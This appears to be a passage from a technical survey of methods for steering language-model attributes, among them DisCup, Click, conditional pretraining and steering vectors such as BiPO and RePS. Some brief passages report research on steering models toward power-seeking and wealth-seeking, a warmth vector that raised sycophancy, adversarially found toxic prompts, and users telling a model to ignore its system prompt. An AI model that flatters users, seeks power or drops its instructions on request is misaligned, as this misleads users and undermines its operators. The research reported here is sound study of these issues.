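The extra control came with higher perplexity, by 10% for positive requests and 24% for negative ones. Some of this may be unavoidable, since a cheerful continuation of a gloomy opening is inherently surprising. But taking more candidates at each position also raised control and perplexity. The unlikelihood term may therefore add nothing that a longer candidate list could not. A fair test would compare the two at equal perplexity.

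For toxicity, the term made almost no difference. The average toxicity score was 0.108 with an ordinary prompt trained on harmless comments, 0.066 with DisCup without the term and 0.064 with it. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the discriminative term made detoxification work. The results are compatible because both methods need information about toxic text. Contrastive prefixes get it from the discriminative term, whereas DisCup already gets it from the classifier that ranks the candidates.

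### Why the film talk disappeared

The last two rows of the table measure how often words from the film reviews appear in text on other subjects. They give the share of generated texts that contain any of ten words common in the reviews: "movie", "movies", "film", "films", "story", "director", "directors", "comedy", "audience" and "drama". The openings came from general web text. For example, the ordinary prompt led to a continuation of "It was a hot alpha release" about a kind of film, while DisCup produced a message thanking someone for their great work.

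About 99% of this repair happened without the unlikelihood term and came from the candidate words used in training. An ordinary prompt is trained to predict the next word of a film review, whereas DisCup rewards only candidates from the frozen model that the classifier scored well. "Film" may be among the frozen model's candidates because the context is a film review, but it gets little weight unless it makes the text sound more positive.

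The count is crude, because "story" is not only a film word and a text can discuss an actor's performance without using any of the ten words. But the drop from 70% to 4% is too large for that to matter much. Methods that leave GPT-2 unchanged and steer it during generation, such as GeDi and DExperts, scored between 2.7% and 4.1% on the same measure, so there seems to be little excess film talk left.

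The discriminative term had no such effect in Ma and colleagues' tests, because contrastive prefixes are still trained mostly to predict the reviews word for word. DisCup avoids this by not training the model to reproduce the reviews.

Five raters also gave each of 80 samples scores out of 10. DisCup averaged 7.8 for sentiment, compared with 5.8 for DExperts and 5.3 for the ordinary prompt, and it came first for fluency and for staying on the subject of the opening. The raters didn't see samples from the version without the unlikelihood term. DisCup took 0.94 seconds to generate 20 tokens, compared with 0.78 for GPT-2 alone. Generation stayed fast because the classifier is needed only in training, where it has to score 70 to 110 candidates at every position of every text.

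The method's prompt can only learn to choose among the frozen model's candidate words, so a poor base model leads to poor text. The classifier's mistakes presumably also carry over, including any tendency to score an unfinished sentence by its last word.

### Click: a margin between whole texts

Click compares whole texts written in response to the same prompt, so it belongs to contrast across texts. Zheng, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *CLICK*, have the model write 20 continuations of each prompt, and a classifier labels each one as wanted or unwanted. Click pairs an unwanted continuation y⁻ with a wanted one y⁺, and for each pair the loss is

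L_c = max( 0, γ + log p(y⁻ | x) − log p(y⁺ | x) )

Here x is the prompt and γ is a margin. The loss pushes the wanted text's log-likelihood up and the unwanted text's down, each with a weight of 1, until the first exceeds the second by at least γ nats. The push is then zero. This penalty does not vanish for long texts, as a whole-text unlikelihood term would. It also stops at the margin, whereas the penalty of He and Glass would continue indefinitely without a stopping rule. The full objective also includes the plain loss on wanted text.

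For sentiment the margin is 15, so the wanted text must be about three million times as likely as the unwanted text. Over 20 tokens, this averages to about a doubling per token. The loss doesn't specify which tokens the difference should come from, so training can concentrate it on a few telling words and leave common words alone. Zheng and colleagues see this freedom as the main advantage over penalising every token.

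In any contrast between texts, one continuation may be less likely than another for reasons unrelated to sentiment, such as clumsy writing. If the wanted text in a pair is clumsy, raising its likelihood teaches the model to write clumsily. Click therefore ranks the continuations from most to least likely and pairs each unwanted one with the most likely wanted one that ranks below it. If continuations 2, 3 and 5 are toxic and 1, 4 and 6 are harmless, Click pairs 2 and 3 with 4, and 5 with 6. It does not use continuation 1, which is already more likely than all the toxic ones.

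The first test used BlenderBot, a dialogue model with 365 million parameters, and conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Toxicity here is the chance that at least one of 25 replies to the same conversation is toxic. The comparison included two other methods from 2022, Director and Cringe. Director adds a classifier to the model's output layer and uses it to adjust next-token probabilities. Cringe extends unlikelihood training by contrasting each token of a toxic text with alternative tokens.

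| Method | Chance of a toxic reply | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training on non-toxic replies | 0.450 | 5.23 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 0.453 | 6.32 |
| Cringe | 0.437 | 9.06 |
| DExperts | 0.303 | 8.92 |
| GeDi | 0.187 | 7.10 |
| Director | 0.164 | 7.93 |
| Click | 0.084 | 6.48 |

Token-level unlikelihood did no better than plain training on the harmless replies, and its perplexity was higher. Click cut toxicity by more than four-fifths at about the same perplexity as unlikelihood. GeDi and Director came closest to Click, but their replies were much less varied.

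The comparison doesn't show that scoring whole texts was responsible, because Click's unwanted texts are also different: they are the model's own replies, while the unlikelihood baseline seems to have used toxic replies from the dataset. This may matter a good deal, since in the repetition experiments of Welleck and colleagues, a brief round of penalties on the model's own continuations lowered repetition from 44.2% to 13.7%, whereas penalties throughout ordinary training lowered it only to 28.3%. A fairer baseline would apply the token-level penalty to the toxic replies that Click uses.

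The same classifier labelled Click's training examples and measured the results, so some of the measured gain could come from the model learning to write toxic text that the classifier misses. However, human raters also found Click's replies less toxic than those of the other methods, and saw no clear difference in fluency between Click and unlikelihood training.

For sentiment, Zheng and colleagues used GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and the same openings as the DisCup tests. Click produced positive text after 85.8% of negative openings, compared with 65.0% for DisCup and 36.4% for DExperts. For negative text after positive openings, the figures were 90.6%, 68.8% and 64.0%. After neutral openings, all three methods scored between 93% and 97%. Click again had an advantage over DisCup because it was trained on labels from the classifier used to measure the results. But raters also judged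 Click's text more positive than that of DExperts in 46% of comparisons and less positive in 20%. When the target was negative text, they judged Click's more negative in 54% and less negative in 14%. The sentiment tests did not include an unlikelihood baseline.

The third test measured repetition, again using GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and Wikipedia articles. Its diversity score is 1 when a text repeats no sequences of two to four words and approaches 0 as repetition increases. Plain training scored 0.04, token-level unlikelihood 0.61 and Click 0.72. Raters preferred Click to unlikelihood overall in 39% of comparisons and the reverse in 25%. Click's perplexity on human text was the worst of the three, at 31.80 compared with 28.57 for unlikelihood and 24.23 for plain training.

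Token-level unlikelihood thus worked well against repetition but not at all against toxicity in the same experiments. This is roughly what would be expected from its gradient, because a repeated word is easy to identify and very likely just before the model repeats it, while the words that make a reply toxic are hard to identify and individually improbable.

### How much the pairing matters

Zheng and colleagues compared their pairing rule with three simpler ones. The table shows the results on all three tasks, with token-level unlikelihood for reference.

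| Method | Chance of a toxic reply | Positive text after negative openings | Perplexity of positive text | Diversity in the repetition test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click, paired by rank | 0.084 | 85.8% | 57.4 | 0.72 |
| Random wanted text | 0.105 | 84.0% | 82.2 | 0.43 |
| Random, but less likely than the unwanted text | 0.105 | 83.8% | 74.0 | 0.39 |
| Least likely wanted text | 0.200 | 80.6% | 109.0 | 0.25 |
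| Token-level unlikelihood | 0.453 | not tested | not tested | 0.61 |

On sentiment, the pairing rule hardly affected control but greatly affected fluency. Pairing unwanted text with the least likely wanted text nearly doubled perplexity, as expected if the loss was promoting clumsy continuations. On toxicity, even random pairing did far better than unlikelihood, so the pairing rule explains little of Click's lead over unlikelihood on that task.

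For repetition, however, Click's diversity score fell from 0.72 to 0.43 with random pairs, well below the 0.61 of token-level unlikelihood. A whole-text penalty is therefore not always better than a token-level one. When a rule can identify the unwanted tokens, penalising them directly works better than comparing poorly matched texts.

As with the other objectives, stronger control made the text somewhat less fluent. Raising the margin or the weight on the contrastive loss lowered toxicity and slightly raised perplexity. Repeating the whole procedure, starting from the trained model, lowered toxicity from 0.084 to 0.056 and raised perplexity from 6.48 to 7.71.

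### Conditioning against penalties in pretraining

DisCup and Click adapt models that have already learned from unfiltered text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) applied such objectives from the start of training and found that plain conditional training did better than a penalty. They trained models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. The three tasks were to avoid toxic text, avoid personal information such as names and phone numbers, and write Python code that follows the PEP8 style guide. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of the training data.

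Alongside standard pretraining, they tested five objectives:

- Conditional training put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence, according to its score, and generation began with the "good" marker.
- Filtering discarded the worst documents and repeated the rest.
- Unlikelihood training used the plain loss on good sentences and penalised every token of bad ones.
- Reward-weighted regression gave better sentences more weight in the plain loss.
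- Advantage-weighted regression did the same after subtracting a learned estimate of the expected score.

Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score of the model's text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Korbak and colleagues also measured how each objective affected the models' ability, by testing how well they predicted text written by GPT-3. Conditional training gave the best combination of low misbehaviour and high ability for toxicity and code, and no objective beat it on both measures for personal information. Filtering was a strong second, but it reduced ability the most on two of the three tasks. Unlikelihood training reduced toxicity substantially and the other two problems only slightly.

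They also fine-tuned the toxicity and personal-information models on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark. The average scores show how much general knowledge of language each objective preserved.

| Pretraining objective | GLUE score, toxicity models | GLUE score, personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
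| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Penalising toxic sentences lowered the average by 3.3 points, with the largest loss on sentiment classification. The unlikelihood model scored 81.9 on that task, compared with 89.0 after standard pretraining and 79.9 with no pretraining. Penalising personal information did not cause a similar loss, but it also achieved little.

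Unlikelihood's one clear success was in resisting prompts designed to produce toxic text. Another language model spent ten rounds searching for prompts that would draw out unwanted text. The most effective prompts for toxicity led to an average score of 0.96 for the standard model, 0.16 for the conditional model and 0.008 for the unlikelihood model. The result also held on a fixed set of provocative prompts. For personal information, however, the unlikelihood model was the least robust, behind even the standard model.

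### Why conditioning did better

Korbak and colleagues suggest that conditional training lets a model learn from all the data without learning to reproduce the bad parts. They didn't test this explanation separately, but it fits how the losses work. A toxic sentence also contains ordinary grammar and facts, and the model still learns to predict these when the sentence is marked "bad". In unlikelihood training, a single distribution has to assign high probability to good sentences and low probability to bad ones, although the two share most of their words.

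Labelling errors also do less harm under conditional training. The toxicity threshold for the unlikelihood model was 0.00078, so a sentence counted as bad if the classifier gave it even a 0.08% chance of being toxic. Many of those sentences must have been harmless. Unlikelihood training teaches the model to avoid them, whereas conditional training, which used a similar threshold, only puts mislabelled sentences under the wrong marker.

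The gradient may explain the poor result on personal information. The next digit of an unfamiliar phone number has a probability of about 0.1, so the gradient on it is small. Most of the probability it loses goes to the other digits, which would make an equally good phone number. For code, the weak effect may come partly from the weight on the penalty, which was 0.01, compared with 1 for the other tasks.

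None of the five objectives included the discriminative term, so the comparison doesn't show whether that term would improve on plain conditioning. It does show that two markers and the plain loss can produce a large contrast between good and bad text when every sentence has a marker and training is long. Qian and colleagues' prefixes had far fewer parameters and far less data, so an added term has more to correct.

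Later work has developed conditioning in pretraining further. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) gives the model the web address of each text's source, much as CTRL did. Starting generation with English Wikipedia's address lowered toxicity, measured with Korbak and colleagues' sampling procedure and classifier. It also lowered toxicity in a standard model, but by less. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) scatters a warning marker through unsafe passages, at positions amounting to 5% of their length. During generation, a search avoids continuations in which the marker is likely to appear.

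### Withholding the reward instead

Conditional training leaves a model able to write toxic text, since it was trained to do so after the "bad" marker. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, object that anyone with the model's weights can manipulate such markers. They propose keeping toxic tokens in the text as context but not training the model to predict them. It must still predict the harmless words that follow, which requires some understanding of the toxic ones. They compared two versions, one with no loss on toxic tokens (masking) and one with an unlikelihood term.

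They continued pretraining OLMo 1B, an open model whose original data had little toxic text, on 4 billion tokens, about 5% of them from Reddit documents that a toxicity filter had rejected. The masking and unlikelihood versions both recognised toxic comments better than a model trained on the same documents with the plain loss, and wrote less toxic text. On harmless Reddit posts, perplexity was 17.14 with masking and 17.91 with unlikelihood, a small difference but larger than the variation between runs. Perplexity on general text was the same.

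The penalty was also more sensitive to labelling errors, as in the earlier pretraining comparison. Wang and colleagues masked every sentence with a toxicity score above 0.0001, but they applied unlikelihood only above 0.99, because penalising the doubtful sentences made the model slightly worse. Masking also handled added toxic data better than unlikelihood did, though they ran that experiment only once per setting.

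In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues tested the penalty on an easier target. They fine-tuned the model on facts about invented authors and tried to keep it from writing those authors' names.

| Treatment of the names in training | Answers containing an author's name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Plain loss | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| No loss on names | 4.1% | 20.8% |
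| Unlikelihood on names | 1.5% | 22.3% |

Most of the reduction came from no longer rewarding the names. The penalty removed more than half of the remaining names without measurably reducing correct answers compared with masking. Here the labels were exact, and the unwanted tokens were the names themselves.

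## Steering vectors trained on text with and without a concept: BiPO and RePS

Later work on attribute control has mostly used models tuned to follow instructions. Such a model will write about casinos when a user asks it to, so a written request is now an alternative to any trained control. A steering vector, one of the smallest trained controls, is a list of numbers, one for each dimension of the model's internal activations, or roughly two thousand for a model with 2 billion parameters. While the model runs, software adds the vector to the activations at one layer, usually at every token. The model's parameters stay frozen, as they do with a prefix.

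Unlike a prefix, a steering vector can be multiplied by a steering factor α to strengthen or weaken its effect. Subtracting the vector should produce the opposite effect.

Researchers first computed these vectors without training. In contrastive activation addition, a widely used method, the model reads hundreds of multiple-choice questions twice, once followed by the letter of the wanted answer and once by the letter of the opposite answer. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations at the two letters. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, found that this difference may not reflect what the model writes next. One question asked whether to report a find of buried gold or keep it secret. They supplied the letter for keeping it secret and added a "wealth-seeking" vector, but Llama-2-7B still recommended honesty. They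 instead trained the vector on the likelihoods of complete responses, using a preference objective.

### Three training objectives

Each training example has an instruction q, a response r⁺ that contains the wanted concept and a response r⁻ that does not. In one example, the instruction asks for minor houses in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, and the concept is online gambling and casinos. The response r⁻ is a plain list of houses, while r⁺ describes them in terms of card games, slot machines and roulette.

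The simplest objective is language modelling, which is plain conditional training with a vector v in place of the attribute value:

L = −log p(r⁺ | q, αv)

Here p(r⁺ | q, αv) is the probability the model gives the response r⁺ to q when α times the vector v is added to its activations. The objective does not use the response without the concept.

Cao and colleagues' objective, bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), adapts Direct Preference Optimization:

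L = −log σ( d · β · [ log( p(r⁺ | q, dv) / p(r⁺ | q) ) − log( p(r⁻ | q, dv) / p(r⁻ | q) ) ] )

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling constant, set to 0.1 in the later experiments described below. Each ratio compares a response's probability under the steered model with its probability under the unsteered model, which serves as the reference. The sign d is randomly +1 or −1, so the same vector has to work in both directions. When d is +1, the loss falls as r⁺ gains on r⁻, and when d is −1, training subtracts the vector and the reverse holds.

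Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, introduced Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS). It builds on SimPO, a 2024 preference objective that drops the reference model and uses the average log-likelihood per token. With n⁺ and n⁻ for the lengths of the two responses, the loss is

L = −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻)

Δ⁺ = (b⁺/n⁺) · log p(r⁺ | q, αv) − (1/n⁻) · log p(r⁻ | q, αv)

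Δ⁻ = (b⁻/n⁻) · log p(r⁻ | q, v removed) − (1/n⁺) · log p(r⁺ | q, v removed)

The Δ⁺ half trains the vector to add the concept, and the Δ⁻ half trains it to suppress the concept. For suppression, RePS does not subtract the vector. It deletes whatever part of each activation h points along v:

h → h − ( max(0, h·v) / ‖v‖² ) · v

An activation that already points away from the concept does not change. This makes the two halves asymmetric. The opposite of a response full of gambling metaphors is an ordinary response, which only needs to lack those metaphors.

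The weight b⁺ is the larger of 1 and log p(r⁻ | q) − log p(r⁺ | q), computed with the unsteered model. The weight b⁻ is the same with the two responses swapped. RePS therefore still uses the unsteered model as a reference to compute the weights.

| | Language modelling | BiPO | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response that training makes more likely with v added | With the concept | With the concept | With the concept |
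| Response that training makes less likely with v added | None | Without the concept | Without the concept |
| Quantity compared | No comparison | Change from the unsteered model | Average per token |
| Second condition in training | None | v subtracted | Direction of v removed |

BiPO and RePS both rely on contrast across texts, since each term in their training objectives compares two responses under one setting of the vector. Using a second setting brings them closer to contrast across values, because training also makes each response more likely under one setting and less likely under the other.

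### How the losses treat unlikely text

Suppose both responses have 100 tokens, and the unsteered model gives the plain list a log-likelihood of −100 and the gambling version −300. BiPO training then moves these to −110 and −270. The gambling version has gained 30 nats and the plain list has lost 10, so the bracketed term in the BiPO loss is 40 and the input to σ is 4. The gradient is now less than 4% of its starting value, so training has almost stopped, even though the plain list is still e¹⁶⁰ times as likely as the gambling version.

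Wu, Yu and colleagues have a similar hypothesis, that the reference keeps BiPO too close to the original model to make drastic changes, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. When the two responses start out about equally likely, the same 40 nats would be plenty.

Language modelling has no such stopping point, because its gradient on the log-likelihood of r⁺ is always 1. RePS also keeps training in this example, because the logistic function barely reduces its gradients. Here b⁺ is 200, so the gradient on the log-likelihood of the gambling version is 200 times that of the plain list. Taken literally, the steering half of RePS is therefore close to language modelling with a very small penalty on neutral text. If the software computes b⁺ from averages per token instead of totals, the ratio is only 2 to 1 and the contrast matters much more.

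### AxBench

Researchers usually test these vectors on the benchmark introduced in *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). It has 500 concepts for each model layer tested, such as "terms related to biochemical compounds and their effects". The concepts come from automatically written labels for the features of sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to break a model's activations into thousands of separate directions without labelled data.

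The original training set for each concept has 72 responses with the concept and 72 without it. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the responses with the concept, and the model to be steered wrote the others. The responses without the concept answer different instructions and are the same for every concept. Preference objectives need two responses to the same instruction, so Wu, Yu and colleagues made 72 pairs per concept by adding a neutral response for each instruction that had a response with the concept.

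In the test, the steered model answers ten new instructions at each of 14 steering factors. Five of the instructions serve to choose the best factor for the concept, and the other five provide the score. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (s_c), for relevance to the instruction (s_i) and for fluency (s_f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / ( 1/s_c + 1/s_i + 1/s_f )

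The score is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. A fluent answer that mentions casinos throughout scores 1.5 if it is only partly relevant to the instruction and 0 if it is irrelevant. An average of 0.7 can therefore come from many mediocre answers or from a mixture of good answers and answers that score zero.

The harmonic mean matters because strong steering damages the rest of the answer. As Wu, Arora and colleagues raised the steering factor, relevance to the instruction fell for every method. At the earlier layers, the concept rating rose and then fell. *PIVOT* (2026), which trains vectors for tutoring moves, reports the same peak at moderate strength.

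Steering vectors scored much lower than a written prompt in the first round of results. The prompt averaged 0.894 across four combinations of Google's Gemma-2 models and layers. Vectors computed from differences in average activations scored 0.239, and vectors trained by language modelling scored 0.026.

### Scores for the three objectives

Wu, Yu and colleagues then trained vectors with all three objectives. They used all 500 concepts for the Gemma-2 models and 100 for the Gemma-3 models.

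| Model and layer | BiPO | Language modelling | RePS | Written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.199 | 0.663 | 0.756 | 0.698 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.173 | 0.568 | 0.606 | 0.731 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.217 | 0.788 | 0.892 | 1.075 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.179 | 0.580 | 0.624 | 1.072 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | not tested | 1.219 | 1.230 | 1.486 |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 24 | not tested | 1.228 | 1.269 | 1.547 |

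RePS beat language modelling in every row, by about 14% in the first and 3% in the last. It beat the written prompt only at layer 10 of the smallest model. On Gemma-3-27B, its gain over language modelling was about an eighth of the gap between language modelling and prompting. The higher scores on Gemma-3 partly reflect changes other than model size, since those models could write up to 768 tokens instead of 128 and Wu, Yu and colleagues had improved the training instructions.

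RePS's advantage was less consistent for trained controls other than vectors. With LoRA, which trains small additions to the model's weights, RePS led in every setting, though by less than 0.01 on the Gemma-3 models. With LoReFT, a small trained edit to the activations of some prompt tokens, RePS scored lower than language modelling on Gemma-2-2B at layer 10 (0.758 against 0.768) and on Gemma-3-12B (0.651 against 0.714).

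Wu, Yu and colleagues also used the vectors to suppress concepts that the user's instruction called for. RePS did slightly worse than language modelling in all four Gemma-2 tests and clearly better on both Gemma-3 models. These results are modest given that half of the RePS objective is devoted to suppression, although the researchers report that leaving that half out gave worse results during development. A written instruction to avoid the concept worked best unless the user told the model to ignore its system prompt. In that case, the vectors worked much better than the written instruction on the larger models.

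### What else differed between the objectives

Language modelling scored 0.072 at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B in the original AxBench results and 0.663 in the later ones. On Gemma-2-9B, its score rose from 0.024 to 0.788. Both sets of results used the same loss, so the details of training mattered far more than the choice between language modelling and RePS.

The steering factor used in training was important. The earlier vectors were trained with a fixed factor of 1, whereas Wu, Yu and colleagues drew a random factor between 2 and 20 at each step for Gemma-2. Activations in these models are large, and a vector that starts near zero takes a long time to grow to a comparable size. With a factor of 10, the same change to the vector has ten times as much effect on the activations as with a factor of 1. Random factors also made the results much less sensitive to the other training settings.

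BiPO did not get this improvement, because Wu, Yu and colleagues trained it only at a factor of 1. Its scores of 0.199 and 0.217 may therefore be most comparable to the original language-modelling scores of 0.072 and 0.024, which are lower. The two sets of experiments also differ in other ways, so neither this comparison nor the table establishes which loss is better.

The comparison between RePS and language modelling is fairer, since both had random factors and the same tuning budget. RePS still had more data, because language modelling never used the 72 neutral responses. A useful control would apply the language-modelling loss to both responses, raising the likelihood of r⁺ with the vector added and of r⁻ with its direction removed. If that did as well as RePS, the benefit would come from the extra text and from training with the direction removed, rather than from comparing the responses.

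The tuning may have favoured RePS slightly. Wu, Yu and colleagues tuned on three concepts, chosen from ten because their scores with RePS-trained vectors tracked the average most closely. They also trained each final vector with a single random seed. In their repeat runs, the best scores differed by up to 0.05. An average over 100 concepts should vary less than that, but a lead of 0.011 on Gemma-3-12B is still weak evidence of a real difference.

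Wu, Yu and colleagues say they do not fully understand why RePS helps. Vectors trained with RePS and with language modelling pointed in similar directions and favoured similar words. When the steering was too strong, RePS vectors produced garbled but recognisable phrases, while language-modelling vectors produced repeated words and punctuation. The language-modelling vectors were better at detecting whether a text contained the concept, although a contrastive loss is usually expected to improve classification first. In a study of refusal, *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found that vectors from plain and preference objectives act through largely the same parts of the network, even when they point in rather different directions.

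### Five hundred concepts, each against neutral text

AxBench has far more concepts than the fourteen-topic DBPedia test, but each vector is trained to separate its concept from ordinary answers, not from the other concepts. A gambling vector that also made the model talk about the stock market would be penalised very little in training, because ordinary answers seldom mention either subject. The judge would not penalise it directly either, since it checks only whether the answer contains gambling, suits the instruction and reads well.

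Unlike the discriminative term, RePS does not train the model to separate easily confused values. Its gain over language modelling is closer to the toxicity result for contrastive prefixes, which also contrasted having a property with lacking it. The gain provides little evidence about whether a contrastive loss helps more as the number of values grows.

AxBench includes some harder negatives, which are responses that use an ambiguous word in a different sense from the one the concept requires. It uses them only to test whether a vector can detect a concept, not in training or in the steering scores.

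Neutral text also differs from concept text in ways unrelated to the concept. In the gambling example, GPT-4o-mini wrote r⁺ as prose, while the model being steered wrote r⁻ as a list. A preference objective rewards the vector for favouring anything that distinguishes r⁺ from r⁻, including prose over lists. A vector trained with a language modelling objective can also learn the prose style, but that objective doesn't specifically discourage lists.

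Some later work uses the same scores for values that are easier to confuse. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steers text towards the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning tasks that runs from remembering to creating. Its method scored highest on five of the six levels. On "understand", it scored 0.950, compared with 0.752 for contrastive activation addition. Every method scored below 0.51 on "remember", which requires the model to stop elaborating. The score rates each level separately, so on its own it doesn't measure how often text meant for one level would pass for another.

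### BiPO and personality traits

BiPO scored poorly on AxBench but did better on personality traits, which Cao and colleagues mainly designed it to control. They trained vectors for Llama-2-7B on pairs of opposite answers and had GPT-4 rate the steered model's responses from 1 to 4. For power-seeking, responses averaged 1.20 with the vector subtracted, 1.67 with no vector and 2.38 with the vector added. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed between 45% and 46% throughout. Adding both the power-seeking and wealth-seeking vectors raised both traits further than either vector did alone, to 2.67 for power and from 1.89 to 2.30 for wealth. The two traits probably overlap, so this may not hold for unrelated ones.

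The main comparisons were with vectors computed without training. BiPO had a wider range of control than these vectors, but the advantage could come from training on full responses rather than from the contrast.

The largest practical use of BiPO is a study of human relationships with AI, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted to set a chatbot's warmth precisely and prevent users from changing it, so they trained a vector for Llama-3.1-70B on about 15,900 pairs of responses. The preferred responses sought a relationship with the user, for example by showing simulated emotion or disclosing personal details, and the rejected ones avoided doing so.

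At strengths from −1 to 1, the vector gave finer control than written prompts. Each unit of strength raised an automatic rating of relationship-seeking by 2.39 points on a ten-point scale. Equivalent steps in a written prompt raised it by 1.83 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 for GPT-4o. When simulated users asked for a different manner mid-conversation, the prompted models' ratings shifted by about four points or more, while the steered model's shifted by less than 0.25, even at strengths of ±1.5. In a calibration study, 297 people perceived a steady increase in relationship-seeking as the strength rose, with no significant loss of coherence.

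Kirk and colleagues then ran two randomised trials with a total of 3,534 UK adults. One group of 2,028 was assigned to talk to the chatbot every weekday for four weeks, and the rest had a single session. People found moderate warmth, at a strength of 0.5, more engaging than coldness or maximum warmth. The warmer versions became less appealing over the month, but people who used them reported more sadness when each week's conversations ended than people who used the colder ones, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. This kind of study needs a steering vector because a prompt could not have set five levels of warmth as reliably.

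Wu, Yu and colleagues cite evidence that BiPO works less well on production-sized models, but a model's size alone clearly doesn't stop it from working. Several features of the relationship study favoured BiPO. The study had about 220 times as many training pairs as each AxBench concept. Its rejected responses showed the opposite behaviour, which suits an objective that trains the vector in both directions. A chatbot can plausibly be warm or formal, so the vector also didn't have to make very unlikely text likely. Finally, Kirk and colleagues trained 32 vectors and chose among them with the help of 1.2 million automatic ratings. They didn't train any with another objective, and plain language modelling might have worked just as well with so much data.

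Along with warmth, the vector changed a measure of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which rose from 36.9% at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. If the warm responses were also more flattering, contrasting them with cold ones would not remove this association, as with the science-themed positive texts described earlier. Performance on most of twelve benchmarks stayed within 2–5% of the unsteered model at strengths between −1 and 1.

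### Later comparisons on AxBench

In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the preference objective keeps its advantage when vectors are better trained. They learned the steering factor together with the vector, which removes the need to search for the best factor after training. In a further version, they added the vector only to a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt, and not to the answer. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the neutral responses and those with the concept, so the two sets don't differ in which model wrote them.

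Each cell below gives the score for language modelling, then for the preference objective. The preference objective is RePS in the first row and one based on SimPO in the others.

| Steering factor and position | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Qwen2.5-32B, layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random factor, all tokens | 0.663 / 0.756 | 0.788 / 0.892 | 0.798 / 0.947 |
| Learned factor, all tokens | 0.736 / 0.769 | 0.821 / 0.886 | 0.919 / 0.982 |
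| Learned factor, few prompt tokens | 0.758 / 0.803 | 0.859 / 0.905 | 1.049 / 1.102 |
| Written prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |

The preference objective did better in every comparison, which strengthens the original evidence for its advantage. But the advantage shrank from between 0.09 and 0.15 with random factors to between 0.03 and 0.07 with learned ones. RePS probably owed part of its original benefit to compensating for badly set strengths. With both changes, language modelling matched the original RePS score on Gemma-2-2B and clearly beat it on Qwen2.5-32B, where the best vector also scored higher than the written prompt.

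Another method matched prompting using the language-modelling loss alone. *HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trained a second network on about 16,000 concepts to produce steering vectors from a written description of the concept. On new instructions for concepts seen in training, it scored 0.742 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.091 on Gemma-2-9B, both at layer 20, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. On unseen concepts, it scored 0.608 and 0.934, below prompting.

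Most of HyperSteer's success came from adapting the vector to the instruction. A version that produced one fixed vector per concept scored 0.751 on the larger model, below the 0.788 of an ordinary vector trained by language modelling. A fixed vector has to add a concept such as gambling to a recipe in the same way as to a history lesson, whereas HyperSteer can treat them differently. HyperSteer's improvement was about three times as large as the gain from RePS on the same model and layer.

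Scores for sparse autoencoders have also improved. They averaged 0.165 in the original AxBench results, which used automatic labels to match features to concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled the features with a supervised procedure and came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA. The original score apparently depended as much on the quality of the labels as on the usefulness of the features.

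AxBench's test instructions are mostly open-ended requests, so its scores don't measure much of the harm that steering does to a model's other abilities. Bao and colleagues also gave the steered models arithmetic word problems. Gemma-2-9B solved 93.0% of them without steering and 88.6% with a written prompt that asked for the concept. With a vector acting on every token, it solved 8.6% when the vector was trained by language modelling and 4.2% when it was trained on preferences. On multiple-choice questions of general knowledge, the same vectors lowered accuracy from 74.0% to 54.2% with language modelling and 41.3% with preference training.

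Applying the vector to only a few prompt tokens prevented most of the damage to arithmetic. The choice of objective then made little difference, with accuracy at 68.4% after language modelling and 66.8% after preference training. The personality vectors of Cao and colleagues and of Kirk and colleagues did far less harm even though they were applied to every token, probably because making a model's manner warmer or more ambitious requires much weaker steering than making it mention casinos in every answer.

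## Many values in recent work: tutors, users and tones

A writing assistant may serve thousands of people. If the attribute is whose style to write in, each person is a separate value, and many of these values are similar. AxBench could contrast text about casinos with ordinary text, but one tutor's manner has no equally obvious contrast, so researchers have to choose one. Recent systems have used an average writer, random other people, similar people, wrong answers, or all the other labels at once.

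### Average and close negatives

Suppose that four maths tutors differ only in how often they use praise and emoji:

| Tutor | Turns about maths | Turns with praise | Turns with an emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Beth | 90% | 80% | 20% |
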